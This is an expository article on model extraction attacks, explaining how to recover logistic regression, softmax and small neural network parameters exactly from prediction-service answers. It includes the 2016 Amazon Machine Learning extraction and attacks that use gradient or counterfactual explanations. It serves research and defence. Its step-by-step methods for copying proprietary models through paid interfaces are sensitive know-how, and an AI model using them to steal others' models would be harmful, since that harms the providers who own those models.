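# Exact parameter recovery from logistic regression and simple neural networks

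## What does it mean to recover a model's parameters exactly?

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model from its answers to chosen inputs. Usually, a company has trained the model and keeps its internals secret, but lets customers send it inputs over an interface, often for a fee per request. The secret model is the *target model*, and a *query* is one input sent to it, together with the answer it returns. The target model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a fixed list of numbers set during training. Each query gives an equation relating the unknown parameters to a known input and output, and an attacker with enough equations can try to solve for the parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) call this an equation-solving attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

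*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to work by Baum in 1991, before cloud services made it pressing. Most of the literature dates from 2016 or later, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers. Researchers have never settled on a vocabulary. They also call the target model an "oracle", "victim model" or "mentor model", and extraction "stealing" or "reverse engineering".

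### The models and their parameters

The simplest target is a linear model, $z = w \cdot x + \beta$. It multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ (the features) by a weight, sums the products, and adds a constant $\beta$, the bias. It therefore has $d + 1$ parameters.

Logistic regression turns the same sum into a probability, for problems with two classes such as spam and legitimate mail. It passes $z$, called the *logit*, through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. A *confidence value* is the probability that the model assigns to a class and returns with its answer. The sigmoid has no parameters, so the model still has $d+1$.

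For $c$ classes, softmax regression gives each class $i$ its own weight vector $w_i$ and bias $\beta_i$, computes $c$ logits $z_i = w_i \cdot x + \beta_i$, and converts them jointly into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A common variant, one-vs-rest, trains a separate logistic regression for each class and then rescales their outputs to sum to one. It has the same number of parameters.

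A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a hidden layer before the softmax regression. Each of its $h$ hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, called its *pre-activation*, and applies a fixed non-linear activation function $g$ to it. The softmax regression then takes the $h$ results as inputs instead of the original features. Deeper networks have several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Four activation functions matter here: the sigmoid; tanh, which has a similar S shape but runs from −1 to 1; ReLU, which is $\max(0,t)$; and Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small positive slope.

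The models are small. In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues used a data set of personal records with 105 features and five classes, and an MLP with 20 hidden neurons. The last column of the table gives the counts for those dimensions.

| Model | Output | Parameters | For $d=105$, $c=5$, $h=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | $w \cdot x + \beta$ | $d+1$ | 106 |
| Logistic regression (two classes) | $\sigma(w \cdot x + \beta)$ | $d+1$ | 106 |
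| Softmax regression | softmax of $c$ linear models | $c(d+1)$ | 530 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | softmax regression on $g(Wx+b)$ | $dh+hc$ weights, $h+c$ biases | 2,225 |

### What a service returns

How tightly each equation constrains the parameters depends on what the service returns. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of access. At the lowest, the service returns only the most likely label, which is called the *label-only* or *hard-label* setting. At the next three levels, it returns that label with its confidence value, the top $k$ labels with theirs, or confidence values for all classes. At the highest, it returns the raw logits. If the service rounds its confidence values, each answer gives a narrow range for the logit instead of a single value.

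Two papers from September 2026 use the phrase "soft label" differently. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses it for probabilities after the softmax. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses "soft-label setting" for access to the logits themselves, which gives the attacker more information.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

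Jagielski and colleagues sort attackers' goals by how closely the copy has to follow the target. For *task accuracy*, the copy only has to give correct answers on the underlying task, so it may even be more accurate than the target. For *fidelity*, it has to agree with the target, mistakes included, on inputs drawn from some chosen distribution. For *functional equivalence*, it has to give the same output as the target on every possible input.

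*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020), a blog post by two of the same researchers, illustrates the difference with a linear classifier. The target is a line through a scatter of points, four of which it puts on the wrong side. A slightly displaced line that leaves every point on the same side has perfect fidelity on those points but is a different function. A line that separates the classes correctly has better accuracy and lower fidelity. Someone who wants to stop paying for the service would choose the accurate line, while someone preparing a further attack, such as crafting inputs to fool the target, needs the line that makes the same errors as the target.

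Training a copy on the target's answers serves the first aim well but struggles to reach full agreement. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, by giving the attacker the same starting weights and the same order of training data as the target, which left only small irregularities in GPU arithmetic to make the two models differ. The copy still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. That is one data set and one way of training, but the cause, tiny numerical differences that grow during training, is general enough to explain why work on functional equivalence solves for the weights directly.

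Equality on every input is hard to verify, too. Even with both sets of weights in hand, Jagielski and colleagues prove, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for the worst cases. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, work with a graded version. Two models $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

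$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

With $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon$ bounds the largest error anywhere in $S$. Ito and colleagues instead measure how often the two models' labels agree, because their attacker never sees numerical outputs.

The 2016 experiments predate this vocabulary. Tramèr and colleagues report a *test error*, the share of held-out data on which the copy and target disagree, and a *uniform error*, the same measure on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. They call one minus either error "extraction accuracy", although in the later terms it measures fidelity. Two models can agree on every label and still assign different probabilities, so they also report the distance between the models' confidence values.

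### Why recovery is always up to symmetries

A stricter goal is a copy whose weights all equal the target's. Jagielski and colleagues dismiss this goal as "purely a strawman". For many networks, different parameters produce exactly the same function, so no number of queries can distinguish them. A change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged is a *symmetry*.

The order of the hidden neurons is the simplest case. Swapping two neurons, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. In matrix form, for any permutation matrix $P$, the network computes the same function if the hidden layer's weights and biases $W, b$ are replaced by $PW, Pb$ and the next layer's weights $V$ by $VP^{-1}$. Twenty hidden neurons have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings. This symmetry holds for every activation function.

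ReLU adds a continuous symmetry, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(at) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for every positive $a$. If a neuron has incoming weights 2 and −4, bias 6 and outgoing weight 3, halving the first three numbers and doubling the last leaves the network's output unchanged. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) describes the same rescaling for Leaky ReLU. The factor must be positive. Abad and colleagues point out that reversing the signs of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias keeps the boundary at which the neuron switches on but swaps its active and inactive sides. An attacker who knows the neuron's *signature*, meaning its incoming weights up to a single non-zero factor, therefore still has to find the sign.

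In a tanh network, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias, and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, because $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$. The sigmoid allows nearly the same change. Since $\sigma(-t) = 1-\sigma(t)$, the flip leaves behind a constant, which the next layer's bias can absorb. Neither activation allows a neuron's weights to be rescaled without changing the function.

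Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) give the general pattern in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*. An affine symmetry is a weighted sum of stretched and shifted copies of the activation function that equals a constant, with no redundant terms. For tanh, it is $\tanh(t)+\tanh(-t)=0$. Some activations have much richer symmetries. A ReLU clipped at 1, written $\rho$, satisfies $\rho(t) = \tfrac12\rho(2t)+\tfrac12\rho(2t-1)$, so two neurons can replace one, and this replacement can be repeated indefinitely. With this activation, the function a network computes therefore doesn't determine even the number of neurons.

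Adding the same vector to every $w_i$ and the same constant to every $\beta_i$ is a symmetry of the softmax, because it multiplies every $e^{z_i}$ by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction. So the confidence values determine only $(c-1)(d+1)$ of the $c(d+1)$ parameters, or 424 of the 530 in the table. Labels determine even less, because multiplying all logits by a common positive number also preserves every label, as Ito and colleagues note. In two-class logistic regression, labels can therefore locate the boundary between the classes but cannot determine how steeply the probability rises across it. With exact confidence values, logistic regression has no symmetry, and its $w$ and $\beta$ are unique.

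For tanh networks, these symmetries account for essentially all the ambiguity. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) recounts Fefferman's proof that, under conditions that typical networks meet, two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by sign changes and the order of their neurons. Vlačić and Bölcskei later removed those conditions, requiring only that every neuron contribute to the output. Both results assume the function is known on its entire domain, and Vlačić and Bölcskei say that they offer no procedure for finding the weights.

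For ReLU, the answer depends on the network. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Phuong and Lampert showed that every architecture has some networks with no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. The same paper finds that other networks have additional symmetries, and that a random choice of weights has a non-zero probability of producing one of these networks. For example, if a neuron never switches on, its incoming weights could be almost anything.

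*Exact recovery* means finding the parameters to numerical precision, up to changes that leave the function the same. To compare a copy with the original weight by weight, researchers first bring both into a standard form. Ito and colleagues rescale each hidden neuron's incoming weight vector to length one and adjust its bias and outgoing weights so that the function stays the same.

### Three uses of the word "invertible"

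The word "invertible" often appears in discussions of these attacks, where it can refer to a model's output function, its hidden activation or a whole layer.

An attacker can recover the logit from a confidence value if the output function is invertible. For the sigmoid, the logit is $z = \ln\!\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The softmax determines the logits only up to a common shift, because $\ln(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$ gives only their differences. Inverting the output turns a logistic regression's answers into linear equations in its parameters, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

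An invertible hidden activation gives different outputs for any two different inputs. Sigmoid, tanh and Leaky ReLU are invertible, but ReLU is not, because it sends every negative number to zero. Invertibility does not necessarily make a network easier to recover, because the attacker does not see the hidden values.

A layer, $x \mapsto g(Wx+b)$, is one-to-one if no two inputs produce the same hidden values. This requires the weight matrix $W$ to have full column rank, even if the activation is invertible. Full column rank means that no non-zero vector $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$; if one did, $x$ and $x+v$ would produce the same hidden values. It requires at least as many neurons as inputs. The MLP in the table maps 105 features to 20 neurons, so there are at least 85 independent directions in which changing the input leaves the hidden values unchanged, whatever the activation. A wide enough ReLU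 layer can be one-to-one even though ReLU itself is not, because $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ and the layer can compute both terms for every input.

All of these concern recovering a model's input from its output when the weights are known. An attacker instead tries to recover the weights from the function the model computes. This can be possible even when the output doesn't uniquely determine the input. The ReLU attack of Jagielski and colleagues, for example, assumes fewer hidden neurons than inputs, so the layer it recovers cannot be one-to-one.

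### What the attacker usually knows

Most attacks on neural networks start from the generous assumptions that Carlini and colleagues listed in 2020. The attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and the width of each), may submit any real-valued input, and sees the complete output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. They also assumed a single output number, for convenience, and ReLU activations, the only condition they considered fundamental to their method. None of these assumptions involves the training data. Ito and colleagues still assume a known architecture, free choice of inputs and high-precision arithmetic, but their attacker sees only the label.

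Real interfaces can fall short of this. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker supplies the feature vector, from indirect queries, in which the service converts a raw input such as text into features by a procedure the attacker may not know. Limited numerical precision can also be a problem, and Abad and colleagues have begun to measure its effects in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

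Knowing the architecture helps an attacker little with logistic regression, where it consists only of the number of features and classes. It has been a substantial help in attacking deep networks. Shen and colleagues report what they believe is the first practical attack on deep ReLU networks that doesn't require this knowledge. The attack guesses the width of each layer in turn and checks the guess against traces that appear during weight recovery. In their experiments, the attacker still sees the raw output.

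## Why do a handful of answers reveal a logistic regression?

By inverting the sigmoid, an attacker can turn each answer from a logistic regression into one linear equation in the model's $d+1$ parameters, so $d+1$ answers can be enough to solve for all of them. Linear regression is easier to start with because it has no sigmoid to invert.

### Linear regression

A linear regression returns $y = w \cdot x + \beta$ itself. The attacker knows $x$ and $y$ but not $w$ or $\beta$, and the unknowns enter the equation only through multiplication by known numbers and addition. After $d+1$ queries $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(d+1)}$, the attacker has the system

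$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x^{(1)} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ 1 & x^{(d+1)} \end{pmatrix}}_{A}
\begin{pmatrix} \beta \\ w \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} y^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ y^{(d+1)} \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The matrix $A$ is square, and if it is invertible the system has exactly one solution. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives linear independence of the vectors $(1, x^{(i)})$ as the condition for invertibility. This means the inputs $x^{(i)}$ must be affinely independent, which for two features means three points that don't lie on one line. Tramèr and colleagues ask for linearly independent inputs, but $d+1$ vectors with $d$ coordinates are always linearly dependent, so the condition they need must be affine independence. Inputs drawn at random from a continuous range are affinely independent with probability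 one.

No set of $d$ or fewer queries can determine the parameters. For any $d$ inputs, there are some $w'$ and $\beta'$, not all zero, with $w' \cdot x + \beta' = 0$ at all of them. Adding any nonzero multiple of these to the true parameters gives a different model with the same $d$ answers.

### Undoing the sigmoid

A logistic regression returns $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x+\beta)})$ instead. Taking the reciprocal and subtracting one gives $(1-p)/p = e^{-(w \cdot x+\beta)}$, and taking logarithms gives

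$$ w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}. $$

The attacker can compute the right-hand side from the answer. The left-hand side is the same as in linear regression, so the matrix $A$, the condition on the inputs and the number of queries, $d+1$, are also the same. The sigmoid offers no protection because it is invertible and has no secret parameters.

*Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected error of an attacker who makes $B$ exact queries to a logistic model with $m$ parameters. When $B < m$, the bound is proportional to $(m-B)/(m+2)$, and it holds even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. It reaches zero at $B = m$, where independent queries recover the parameters.

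Take a model with two features, $w = (2, -1)$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The attacker sends three inputs and receives probabilities to four decimal places:

| Input | Answer $p$ | $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5002 | $\beta = 0.5002$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.4994 | $w_1 + \beta = 2.4994$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5002 | $w_2 + \beta = -0.5002$ |

The first equation gives the bias. Subtracting it from the other two, using the unrounded logits, gives $w_1 = 1.9992$ and $w_2 = -1.0003$. All three parameters are correct to within 0.001, and the remaining error comes entirely from rounding the answers to four digits. A fourth query can check the result. At (1, 1), the recovered model predicts a probability of about 0.8174 (a logit of about 1.5), and the target returns 0.8176. A large mismatch would mean that the target is not a logistic regression in these features.

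The same choice of inputs works for any number of features. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, read the bias from the all-zero input and each weight from an input with a single feature set to 1. They also needed a version for services that refuse zeros. Their target was LORIS, a public logistic regression on a US government website that predicts cancer patients' response to immunotherapy, and its web form accepts only positive values. In that case two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in feature $j$ are enough:

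$$ w_j = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(x) - \operatorname{logit}(x')}{x_j - x'_j}, $$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x)$ is the logit computed from the answer to $x$. The bias then follows from any one of the answers. Using one common starting input for all features keeps the total at $d+1$. Because the LORIS website rounds its probabilities, the coefficients that they recovered from it were noisy.

The attack also works if the owner standardised the features before training, by subtracting each feature's mean $\mu_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues show that a model with weights $\tilde w_j$ on standardised features is the same function as a model with weights $\tilde w_j/\sigma_j$ and an adjusted bias on the raw features. An attacker who queries with raw values recovers the weights $\tilde w_j/\sigma_j$ without learning the means or standard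 deviations.

### Why the cost is so low

The derivation doesn't use the training data. A larger training set may change the values of $w$ and $\beta$, but not how many there are. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, the Adult (Income) set of personal records has 48,842 rows and 108 features, so its model takes 109 queries. Mushrooms has only 8,124 rows but 112 features, so its model takes 113.

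Tramèr and colleagues see this as a threat to providers that recover training costs through prediction fees. A customer can extract the model by paying for $d+1$ predictions, so anyone who expects to need more than that saves money by extracting it first.

The attacker can also choose all the inputs in advance, because no query depends on an earlier answer. The attack therefore fits into a single batch request, and the attacker can invert $A$ before sending it. By contrast, when a service returns only labels, the standard attack on linear classifiers has to search for the decision boundary step by step.

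Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on logistic regressions they had trained on six two-class data sets. They queried each model locally $d+1$ times, which meant 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with their targets on every held-out example and every uniformly random input tried, and their probabilities differed by less than $10^{-9}$ on average. The researchers estimated that an extraction would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices at the time. These results confirm the algebra under good conditions, since the targets were the researchers' own models and the answers had full numerical precision. Their attacks on Amazon's live service involved further obstacles.

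### Several classes: the softmax

With $c$ classes, each probability depends on all the logits, but the softmax's shared denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. Taking one class, numbered 0, as a reference, the attacker gets

$$ \ln\frac{p_i}{p_0} = z_i - z_0 = (w_i - w_0)\cdot x + (\beta_i - \beta_0). $$

This is linear in $x$ and in the unknown differences. One full probability vector gives $c-1$ such equations, one for each class other than the reference. Each of these classes has its own linear system with $d+1$ unknowns, and all the systems share the matrix $A$. So $d+1$ queries are enough, however many classes there are. Fewer are not enough, for the same reason as before.

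The class probabilities from a logistic regression reveal only the differences between the logits. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) gives an example with three classes, whose probabilities are 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. The weights and input in the example give logits of 6.67, 4.34 and 3.80. The log-ratios of neighbouring probabilities are 2.334 and 0.539, close to the true logit differences of 2.33 and 0.54, but logits of 2.87, 0.54 and 0 would have produced the same probabilities. The paper solves for some of a person's features from known weights, instead of solving for weights from known features. Both are possible because the equation relating the log-ratios to the weights and features is linear in each.

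Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, resolves the ambiguity by setting the reference class's parameters to zero, and proves that the rest are then exactly recoverable. The result also covers a softmax regression on top of a fixed, public feature extractor, such as an image encoder. The attacker runs the extractor locally and needs one query per output feature, provided that the queries' feature vectors form an invertible matrix. Recovery therefore works even if the answer depends nonlinearly on the raw image, as long as the secret part is linear in features the attacker can compute.

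Attacks on deeper networks begin with the same step. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which studies networks with an activation similar to Leaky ReLU, converts sigmoid scores into raw outputs and softmax scores into differences between raw outputs. An attack designed for raw outputs then works with small adjustments.

### Solving the same system by optimisation

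Tramèr and colleagues instead treated each softmax answer as $c$ non-linear equations in the $c(d+1)$ parameters, wrote that the system has no analytic solution, and fitted a copy numerically. Their program minimised the logistic loss, which measures the mismatch between the copy's probabilities and the target's, plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty selects one of the infinitely many solutions that differ by a common shift, so the problem has a single minimum, which standard software finds. But the penalty also moves the copy's probabilities slightly away from the target's, so a near-exact copy needs a very small penalty.

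They didn't know beforehand how many queries they would need, so they tried several numbers. On Adult (Race), the five-class data set with 105 features, a softmax model has 530 parameters. With 265 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of held-out examples and 99.75% of uniformly random inputs. With 530 queries, it agreed on all of them, and the fitting took 3.1 seconds on a laptop. By the log-ratio argument, 106 queries determine everything that can be determined, so the small disagreement at 265 queries probably came from the fitting procedure.

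With one query per parameter, the extracted models matched all of the original models' labels across seven multiclass data sets, and their probabilities differed by less than $10^{-7}$ on average. The table compares the query count for each data set with the number that the log-ratio method needs for a softmax model.

| Data set | Classes $c$ | Features $d$ | One query per parameter, $c(d+1)$ | Log-ratio method, $d+1$ |
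|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Iris | 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5-Class | 5 | 20 | 105 | 21 |
| Steak Survey | 5 | 40 | 205 | 41 |
| GSS Survey | 3 | 101 | 306 | 102 |
| Adult (Race) | 5 | 105 | 530 | 106 |
| Digits | 10 | 64 | 650 | 65 |
| Average | | | 260 | 49 |

The gap matters more for large models. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a softmax model with 412,160 unknown weights that recognises 40 people from photographs of 10,304 pixels each. They sent 41,216 queries and described the system of equations as under-determined. After ten hours of computation, they had a copy whose probabilities differed from the target's by about $10^{-3}$. If each query returned all 40 probabilities at full precision, about 10,300 well-chosen queries would have been enough to determine every weight difference by solving a linear system with one matrix shared across classes.

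Optimisation is more general than solving linear equations, because the same program also works for models whose equations stay nonlinear after taking logarithms, including multilayer perceptrons and one-vs-rest classifiers.

### Why one-vs-rest models stay non-linear

In a one-vs-rest model, $p_i = \sigma(z_i)/\sum_j \sigma(z_j)$. Taking the ratio of two probabilities still removes the denominator, but the sigmoids remain:

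$$ \ln\frac{p_i}{p_0} = \ln\big(1+e^{-z_0}\big) - \ln\big(1+e^{-z_i}\big). $$

Neither term on the right is linear in the parameters. If the service also returned the total $S = \sum_j \sigma(z_j)$, the attacker could multiply each probability by $S$ and invert each sigmoid, which would reduce the problem to $c$ ordinary logistic regressions. The service doesn't return $S$, so every query adds one unknown.

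One-vs-rest makes the computation harder but doesn't do much to hide the parameters. Each answer still contains $c-1$ independent numbers, so counting equations against unknowns gives a minimum of 133 queries for the Adult (Race) model, compared with 106 for softmax. Tramèr and colleagues' optimiser reached 99.98% agreement with 265 queries and full agreement with 530, in 3.5 seconds. Counting equations doesn't prove that a solution is unique, but their results give no sign that one-vs-rest is a meaningful defence.

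All of this assumes that the attacker solves for the right kind of model. Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect of using the wrong kind by copying the 530-parameter softmax model with a multilayer perceptron of 1,000 hidden neurons. Even with 5,300 queries, ten times as many as before, the copy matched only 99.5% of labels, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01 instead of less than $10^{-7}$.

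### Which inputs make the system numerically safe

Any affinely independent inputs would do if the answers were exact. Real answers have a limited number of digits, and the choice of inputs decides how much a small error in them grows. Yao gives a bound for this. If every recovered logit, or log-ratio for softmax, is within $\eta$ of the truth, the recovered parameter vector $\hat\theta$ of each class satisfies

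$$ \|\hat\theta - \theta\| \le \|A^{-1}\|\,\sqrt{d+1}\;\eta . $$

The norm $\|A^{-1}\|$ is the largest factor by which $A^{-1}$ can stretch a vector. This factor is small when the inputs are well spread out in every direction, and large when they nearly fall on a common line or plane, or lie close together.

For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the earlier example, this factor is about 1.9. If the attacker instead uses (0, 0), (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001), the points are still affinely independent, but the factor rises to about 1,700. The four-digit answers become 0.6225, 0.6229 and 0.6222. They differ so little that rounding distorts the differences, and the attacker recovers weights of 1.70 and −1.28 instead of 2 and −1.

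Spacing the inputs too far apart can push the probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and large changes in the logit barely move the probability. An error of $\delta$ in a probability $p$ becomes an error of roughly $\delta/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ in the logit, which is $4\delta$ at $p = 0.5$, about $14\delta$ at 0.9241, and about $1{,}000\delta$ at 0.999. At (5, 0) the example model has a logit of 10.5, and its answer rounds to 1.0000 at four decimals. The logit computed from that answer is infinite, so the attacker learns only that the true logit is large.

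This saturation still occurs at full precision, but at larger logits. In 64-bit arithmetic, the usual formula for the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for logits above about 37. Floating-point numbers keep their relative precision near zero, so the attacker can still accurately recover a logit of −37 from its probability, about $8.5 \times 10^{-17}$. Rounding to a fixed number of decimals removes this advantage, because it discards small differences equally near 0 and near 1.

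The safest inputs are therefore far apart from one another but produce probabilities in the middle of the range. If an attacker starts from an input with probability 0.5 and changes one feature, a fixed error in the answers distorts the recovered weight least when the change moves the logit by about 2, to a probability near 0.87. The right step depends on the weight, which the attacker doesn't know yet. The attacker can use a rough first batch to choose a better second one, but the attack then takes more than one request. The attacker can also send more than $d+1$ queries, discard the saturated answers and fit the rest by least squares, which averages out some of the error. Tramèr and colleagues scaled all numeric features to the range from −1 to 1, which makes extreme logits less likely, and they received full-precision answers, with several more digits than the attack needed.

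Softmax models need more care because a log-ratio is only as accurate as the less accurate of its two probabilities. As Yao notes, bounding the error from rounded or noisy answers requires both probabilities to stay away from zero. With many classes, most probabilities may be tiny. It helps to choose a reference class that is reasonably likely on all the queried inputs. The attacker can also replace an unusable ratio with one from a further query.

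Some sets of inputs cannot determine the parameters, however precise the answers are. Services often encode a category such as occupation as a group of features, one per occupation, with exactly one set to 1 and the rest set to 0. If the service accepts only valid codes, these features add up to 1 in every query, so $A$ is never invertible. Adding a constant to all the weights in the group and subtracting it from the bias then leaves every permitted answer unchanged. The attacker can set one weight in each group to zero and solve for the remaining parameters. These may differ from the owner's, but the copy gives the same probability on every input the service accepts.

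## Does the attack work on real prediction services?

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted four logistic models from Amazon Machine Learning, a cloud service that trained models on customers' data and answered prediction queries. Each copy gave the same label as its target on every input they tested, and no extraction cost more than $0.15. They had trained all four targets in their own Amazon accounts, so the experiment exposed nobody else's model. But they could reach the models only through Amazon's prediction interface, as an outside attacker would.

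| Data set | Classes | Queries in local tests | Queries on Amazon | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 2 | 3 | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Iris | 3 | 15 | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Digits | 10 | 650 | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Adult (Income) | 2 | 109 | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |

For Digits, the researchers had switched off Amazon's default processing of numeric features, so the attack was the same as on their own computer. For the other three data sets, Amazon transformed the inputs before passing them to the model. The attack used the additional queries to work out the transformation and solve for the extra weights it created.

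These settings and prices are out of date. AWS says in *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* that it no longer updates the service or accepts new users, and it directs customers to a successor, SageMaker AI. The 2016 results may not apply to newer services, because the attack depends on what an interface returns and accepts. Amazon returned probabilities with 16 significant digits and answered queries with missing features, while BigML, a competitor, gave five decimal places. The 2026 attack on the LORIS website is a more recent test on a live interface, though its target was already public and rounding left the recovered coefficients noisy.

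Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that providers can also monitor queries for signs of extraction. A few hundred queries is little traffic for a paying customer, so a monitor would have to detect unusual inputs rather than high query volume.

### Getting past the preprocessing

To write a linear equation, the attacker has to know the numbers that the model multiplies by its weights. Amazon's customers sent raw values, such as an age or an occupation, and the service converted them into a longer list of features in two ways.

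It one-hot encoded categories, giving each possible value its own 0-or-1 feature. An attacker who knows the permitted values can apply the same encoding on their own computer.

Amazon applied quantile binning to numeric features, which divides a feature's range into bins that each hold about the same number of training examples. It then created one 0-or-1 feature per bin. Each bin has its own weight, so the model's output is constant within a bin and jumps at its edges. The edges depend on the private training data, so the attacker has to find them through queries.

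Tramèr and colleagues used a line search to find the bin edges. They queried two values of one feature while holding all the others fixed. If the answers differed, the values lay in different bins, with at least one edge between them. Querying the midpoint showed which half contained an edge, and they repeated this until they had located each edge to within 0.001. For a range of length 1, that takes ten halvings per edge. Because each answer has 16 digits, two bins are very unlikely to give the same result.

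The search requires extra queries, and each step depends on the previous answer, so the attacker can no longer submit all the queries in one batch. To save queries, the researchers reused the line-search answers as equations for the weights.

Even with the edges known, complete queries cannot separate the weights within such a group of 0-or-1 features from the bias. Amazon's service removed this difficulty because, when a query omitted a raw feature, it set all the features derived from it to zero. A query that specified only an age therefore returned a logit equal to the bias plus the weight of one age bin.

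The attacker still needs the bias. If the service answers a completely empty query, the resulting logit is the bias. Otherwise, three queries are enough: one specifying only feature $a$, one specifying only feature $b$, and one specifying both. Writing $z$ for the logits,

$$ z(a) + z(b) - z(a,b) = (\beta + w_a) + (\beta + w_b) - (\beta + w_a + w_b) = \beta . $$

Every remaining weight then takes one query. The total is still one more than the number of features, but now counted after the transformation.

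Scaling is much easier to deal with than binning because the attacker doesn't have to discover it. The weights that the attacker recovers for the raw inputs absorb the scaling, as they do with standardised features. Tramèr and colleagues note that this works for any model whose first layer is linear, including multilayer perceptrons. The weights can't absorb binning because a step function isn't linear in the raw value.

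Amazon's documentation didn't mention one-hot encoding or how the service handled missing inputs, so the researchers guessed, extracted a model under each guess, and checked its predictions against the target's. They call this "extract-and-test". The attacker can test every guess with the same answers from the service, so a wrong guess takes more computation but no new queries. Extract-and-test led them to conclude that Amazon used softmax regression, while BigML used one-vs-rest and added features to indicate missing values. They didn't test transformations of text or products of several features, though they expected both to be easy to reverse-engineer.

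### Explanations as additional equations

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. For a linear model, one explanation can contain as much information as $d+1$ ordinary answers.

The clearest case is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input feature changes. Basic saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an input, display it directly. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out that the gradient of $w \cdot x + \beta$ is $w$ at every input, so one gradient query reveals all the weights.

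Logistic regression takes one more step, because the gradient of its probability is $p(1-p)\,w$ and the attacker must divide by $p(1-p)$ to get the weights. The attacker knows $p$ from the service's answer. In the earlier example with $w = (2,-1)$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the input (0, 0) gives $p = 0.6225$ and a gradient of $(0.470, -0.235)$. Dividing by $p(1-p) = 0.235$ gives the weights, and because the input is zero, the logit of $p$ is the bias. One query therefore recovers the whole model if the service returns the gradient with its signs and scale intact.

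Gradients also help against models that aren't linear. Milli and colleagues prove that an attacker can recover a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons using a number of gradient queries proportional to $h \log h$, if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. The number doesn't grow with the number of inputs. In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries.

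A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. A lender might use one to tell a rejected applicant what income would have been enough. For a linear classifier, the changed input, called the counterfactual, lies on the decision boundary. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one such point determines the entire boundary if the service measures the change by a differentiable distance, such as straight-line distance. With straight-line distance, the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the step from the input to its counterfactual points along $w$ or directly against it.

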